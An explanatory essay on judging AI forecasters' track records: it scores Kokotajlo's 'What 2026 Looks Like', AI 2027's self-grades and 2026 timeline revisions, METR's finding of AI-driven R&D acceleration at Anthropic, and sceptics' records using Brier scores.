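Forecasters chosen for their past success can keep a large advantage even when luck matters a lot. Superforecasters were the top 2% of the project's volunteers, and the top 2% of a bell curve average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If results in consecutive years correlate at 0.3, this group should still average 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in the second year. However, their later scores may partly reflect the benefits of working in teams rather than the skill they started with. Predicting an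 "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, also requires judgments that nobody has yet had a chance to practise.

### How to check a record

1. List every forecast the person made before the outcomes were known, including revisions and forecasts that are still open. Keep the date and the original wording.
2. Estimate how many other people were making predictions that would have made them famous if events had gone differently.
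3. Pick a baseline, such as the continuation of a trend or what a well-informed colleague would have said at the time.
4. Score the misses by the same rule as the hits, and don't let the forecaster or her friends do it alone.
5. Write down the reasons for each forecast and check them separately. A good argument can lead to a wrong date, and a bad one to the right date.

### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

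Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that covers 2022 to 2026 year by year, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The table lists some of its more specific claims. The outcomes come from Collier's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and from two other assessments discussed below.

| Claim | Outcome |
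|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within about a year | Broadly right. OpenAI's revenue passed $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
| In 2024, the largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | Close. Grok-2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | Happened in late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024, thanks to many new factories | The shortage got worse |
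| By 2025, "bigger" is out of fashion and models run for longer before they answer | Right |
| AI masters the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 | A system called Cicero did well at it in 2022 |
| AI propaganda helps to split the internet into separate worlds by 2026 | Did not happen |
| In 2026, hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Right or too low. Kokotajlo says it is already billions |

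Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* sums up Kokotajlo's essay with "He got it all right" and then lists exceptions, including chip exports, Diplomacy and propaganda. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, worked on AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, so his verdict is not independent.

The most systematic assessment is *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025). Its author extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from the text:

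| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, were added incorrectly.) The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year of a story builds on the last. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than those about society, and when Kokotajlo was wrong about AI's abilities, he tended to underestimate them.

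This is an impressive result for an essay that Kokotajlo offered as one plausible future, but the grader spent only about an hour on the assessment and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, who had not reviewed all of them carefully. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", are hard to score.

The grader provided a rough baseline by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Every prediction he marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo made no errors on what was then the expert consensus. The post also compares him with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. On a scale from 0 to 2, Asimov averaged 0.82 in an earlier study, while Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 (or 47 ÷ 35 = 1.34 by the table's own counts). The grader admits that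 this comparison is unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. A better comparison would be with other people who followed language models closely in 2021, some of whom might have called much of the essay obvious.

Kokotajlo's competitors are hard to count. Few people write detailed stories about the next five years, and the luckiest of ten equally skilled writers would score only about 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average. Luck is therefore a weaker explanation for his success than it would be for the winner of a large tournament. But the field also includes everyone who made bold AI predictions in another form and whom nobody interviews about them now. The 35 predictions aren't independent, since many follow from one idea, that companies would keep enlarging language models and find customers for them.

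Kokotajlo's reasoning held up unevenly. He started with models that predict text and asked what the obvious next step would be, which led him to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves, and then to groups of cooperating agents. AI did develop in roughly that order, although he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He correctly predicted that agents would arrive in 2025, but he thought useful ones would come from training language models to play games. Companies instead trained them on programming, mathematics and web research. He says he extrapolated his propaganda forecast from the political leanings of technology companies in 2021, which then changed.

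The essay therefore gives good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously on how AI products will develop over a few years, but less reason to trust him on politics or on what happens once AI does its own research. He made a similar distinction when Collier asked how much more readers should believe him because of the essay. He answered "not zero, but not infinite either", and noted that AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technological upheavals.

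### How the AI 2027 team graded its scenario

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. For each quantity, the team estimated how fast reality moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means equally fast and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The accuracy of the forecasts varied greatly between measures. The team expected AI systems to go from 72% to 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best system reached 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what the team expected. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than forecast. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but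 the team later judged the actual lead to be two months at most.

The overall grade depends on the averaging method, and the 65% comes from averaging by category. Over the 15 individual predictions, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%, largely because seven of them concern computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The team prefers 65% because it regards computing power as a less direct sign of AI progress. This choice lowers the team's own grade, so self-flattery can't be the motive. In the version of the team's model closest to the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen after 35 months, in March 2028. At 84%, it would happen eight months earlier, in July 2027.

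One grade also depends on which version of the forecast is scored. METR's measure of task length at 80% success rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the team first published, which contained an error. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's blog was still asking for the original release dates and task lengths. A strict scorer should use the erroneous graph, because that is the forecast readers saw in 2025. The corrected run is useful for judging the model behind it.

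In August 2026 the team graded itself again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Whether AI 2027 was a good forecast depends on which forecasts it is compared with. At the 65% pace graded for 2025, the scenario was about 1.5 times too fast. Someone who had expected 43% of its pace would have been too slow by the same factor, so the 2025 grades favour AI 2027 only over people who expected even slower progress.

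### The revisions of 2026

A scenario is only one of the team's forecasts, and its members have changed their dates repeatedly, moving them later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model in December that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April revision mainly to faster progress on METR's measure and to the quality of new coding agents. The automated coder in the table is an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

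| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone. Kokotajlo's August median for that milestone was still about the end of 2028, so the November revision was larger than it appears in the table.

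Changing a forecast is not a fault, and it would be odd if nine months of news had not changed the team's. The reversal of direction doesn't count against the team either, because a forecaster who could predict the direction of her next revision should already have made it. But revisions can be too large. If a forecaster starts at probability p on a yes-or-no question and responds correctly to news, the squares of all her changes until the question resolves should add up to p × (1 − p) on average. If she starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50% to 20%, 60%, 30%, 80% and finally 100% has a total of 0.63. One such path may be bad luck, but several would show that she overreacts.

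Professional forecasters seem to overreact when forecasting far ahead. Halperin and Mazlish studied average survey forecasts of economic variables in 89 countries, some dating back to 1989. Forecasters revised their forecasts too little when predicting up to a year ahead and too much when predicting two or more years ahead. In November 2026 most of 2027 was less than a year away, so even if the finding carries over to AI, it gives no reason to think the November revision was too large. It is more relevant to the April revisions, which concerned dates over two years ahead.

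The revisions also make it harder to judge who was right. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, many people will remember the title of AI 2027. They should also remember that in August 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the team's model implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The team now thinks this has happened. A forecast of 4% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.92.

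In August the team had found it somewhat encouraging that three methods, based on task length, programmers' productivity and revenue, gave similar dates. That agreement did not prevent the miss. The simplest version of the productivity method shows how much depends on the inputs. It assumes that the speed-up programmers get from AI, minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

months = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

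Kokotajlo's medians are a 5-month doubling time, a needed speed-up of 20 and a present speed-up of 2. They give 5 × log₂(19) = 21 months, or May 2028. A present speed-up of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives September 2027, and one of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR experiment, gives May 2029. METR thinks a selection effect made its range too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff may be biased in the other direction.

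Lifland and Kokotajlo also need separate scores. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027, while Kokotajlo's dates imply about 30%. If it arrives by then, Lifland's Brier score will be 0.81 and Kokotajlo's 0.49. If it doesn't, their scores will be 0.01 and 0.09. Both forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so neither could be scored if companies deliberately slowed down.

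### The evidence behind the November forecast

The November revision was based mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

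Lifland and colleagues turned this into an acceleration due to AI of 1.7 times. The calculation is easy to reproduce from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. At the low end, the same formula gives 1.24, which would have been unsurprising. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. The investigation is therefore compatible with either a surprising result or an expected one.

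Readers can't narrow the range themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

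Several other well-known people revised their views in the same week, in response to the same report. Ajeya Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR, but she did not work on this investigation and had not seen the redacted passages. Mother Jones reports that she is married to Paul Christiano, who was also prominent in raising the alarm in November. Their statements may all be correct, but together they count for little more than one reading of METR's evidence.

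Christiano's best-known warning also can't be scored, because it gives no numerical probability. He sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. The deadline is clear, but "reasonable" could mean 5% or 40%. If neither happens by May 2027, a 5% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.0025 and a 40% forecast would get 0.16, and readers won't know which score to give him.

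Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also argues that the revisions should have come months earlier, because the documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, published six weeks before METR's report, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That is a good objection to anyone who ignored the published estimate. His claim that he was not surprised should be checked, like everyone else's, against probabilities he wrote down before November.

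The most detailed sceptical reply is Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam uses data from inside AI companies to estimate how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. He gets about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. According to Naam, the original AI 2027 scenario implied tasks more than 100 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend implied.

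AI 2027 forecast task lengths on METR's scale, and Naam himself acknowledges that it predicted a large gap between such tests and real work, so it would be wrong to record this as a hundredfold miss. On METR's scale, its forecasts for 2025 were between roughly right and one and a half times too fast. Naam's data count against AI 2027's reasoning, in particular the step from longer test tasks to automated research, which METR's findings support. Outsiders can't yet reconcile the two sets of findings, because they rest on different companies and measures, and Anthropic has not released data like OpenAI's.

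A retrospective by Scott Alexander, which a reader quotes in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, shows why a forecaster's reasons should be checked separately from the forecast. Cotra's older model of AI timelines was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Over five years, that is a factor of 3.7 instead of 243. The model looks too slow if we check only its date, but its parts included some very good forecasts and one bad one, which was the one Cotra had said she was least certain about.

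### Sceptics by the same standard

Kokotajlo told Collier that over the last decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". His example of someone who was right was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. But that forecast hasn't resolved, so it can't show that Legg was more accurate than the moderates. Kokotajlo also mentioned people who were too bullish, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Kokotajlo's impression that they are far fewer than the people who dismissed AGI may well be correct, but it comes from memory, and no one has listed and scored both groups.

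Bullish predictions have had more scrutiny, partly because they tend to be specific. *2025 in AI predictions* collects claims that came due that year and marks several as false. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, but the best system scored 37.2%. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it marks three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade. "On track" is an interim judgment, so the only firm verdict is the one marked clearly wrong. But the scorecard states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later.

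Comparable scorecards for well-known sceptics are scarce. One forecast that will be worth scoring is from FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the AI 2027 project's timelines forecast and expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other authors did. Six months later, FutureSearch pointed out that the researcher Andrej Karpathy also had much longer timelines, but his agreement is another opinion and can't show whether FutureSearch was right.

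Scoring forecasts year by year can make sceptics look better than they are for a long time. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each year and an enthusiast gives it 20%. In a year without AGI, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.04, so the sceptic gains about 0.04 on the enthusiast. In the year AGI arrives, their scores are 0.98 and 0.64, so she loses 0.34. She needs nine years without AGI before then to stay ahead overall. After only three such years her record would look perfect, but so would the record of someone who had never thought about AI and always predicted that nothing would happen.

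A fairer test would have both sides answer the same near-term questions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) offers a simple format. For each of five areas, including game play, game design and mathematics, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of mastering by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the forecaster is well calibrated, AI should master about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If AI masters all ten, she expected too little progress, and if it masters none, she expected too much. A sceptic would pick easier tasks than an enthusiast, and by December readers could see whose picks came closer to the expected four and one.
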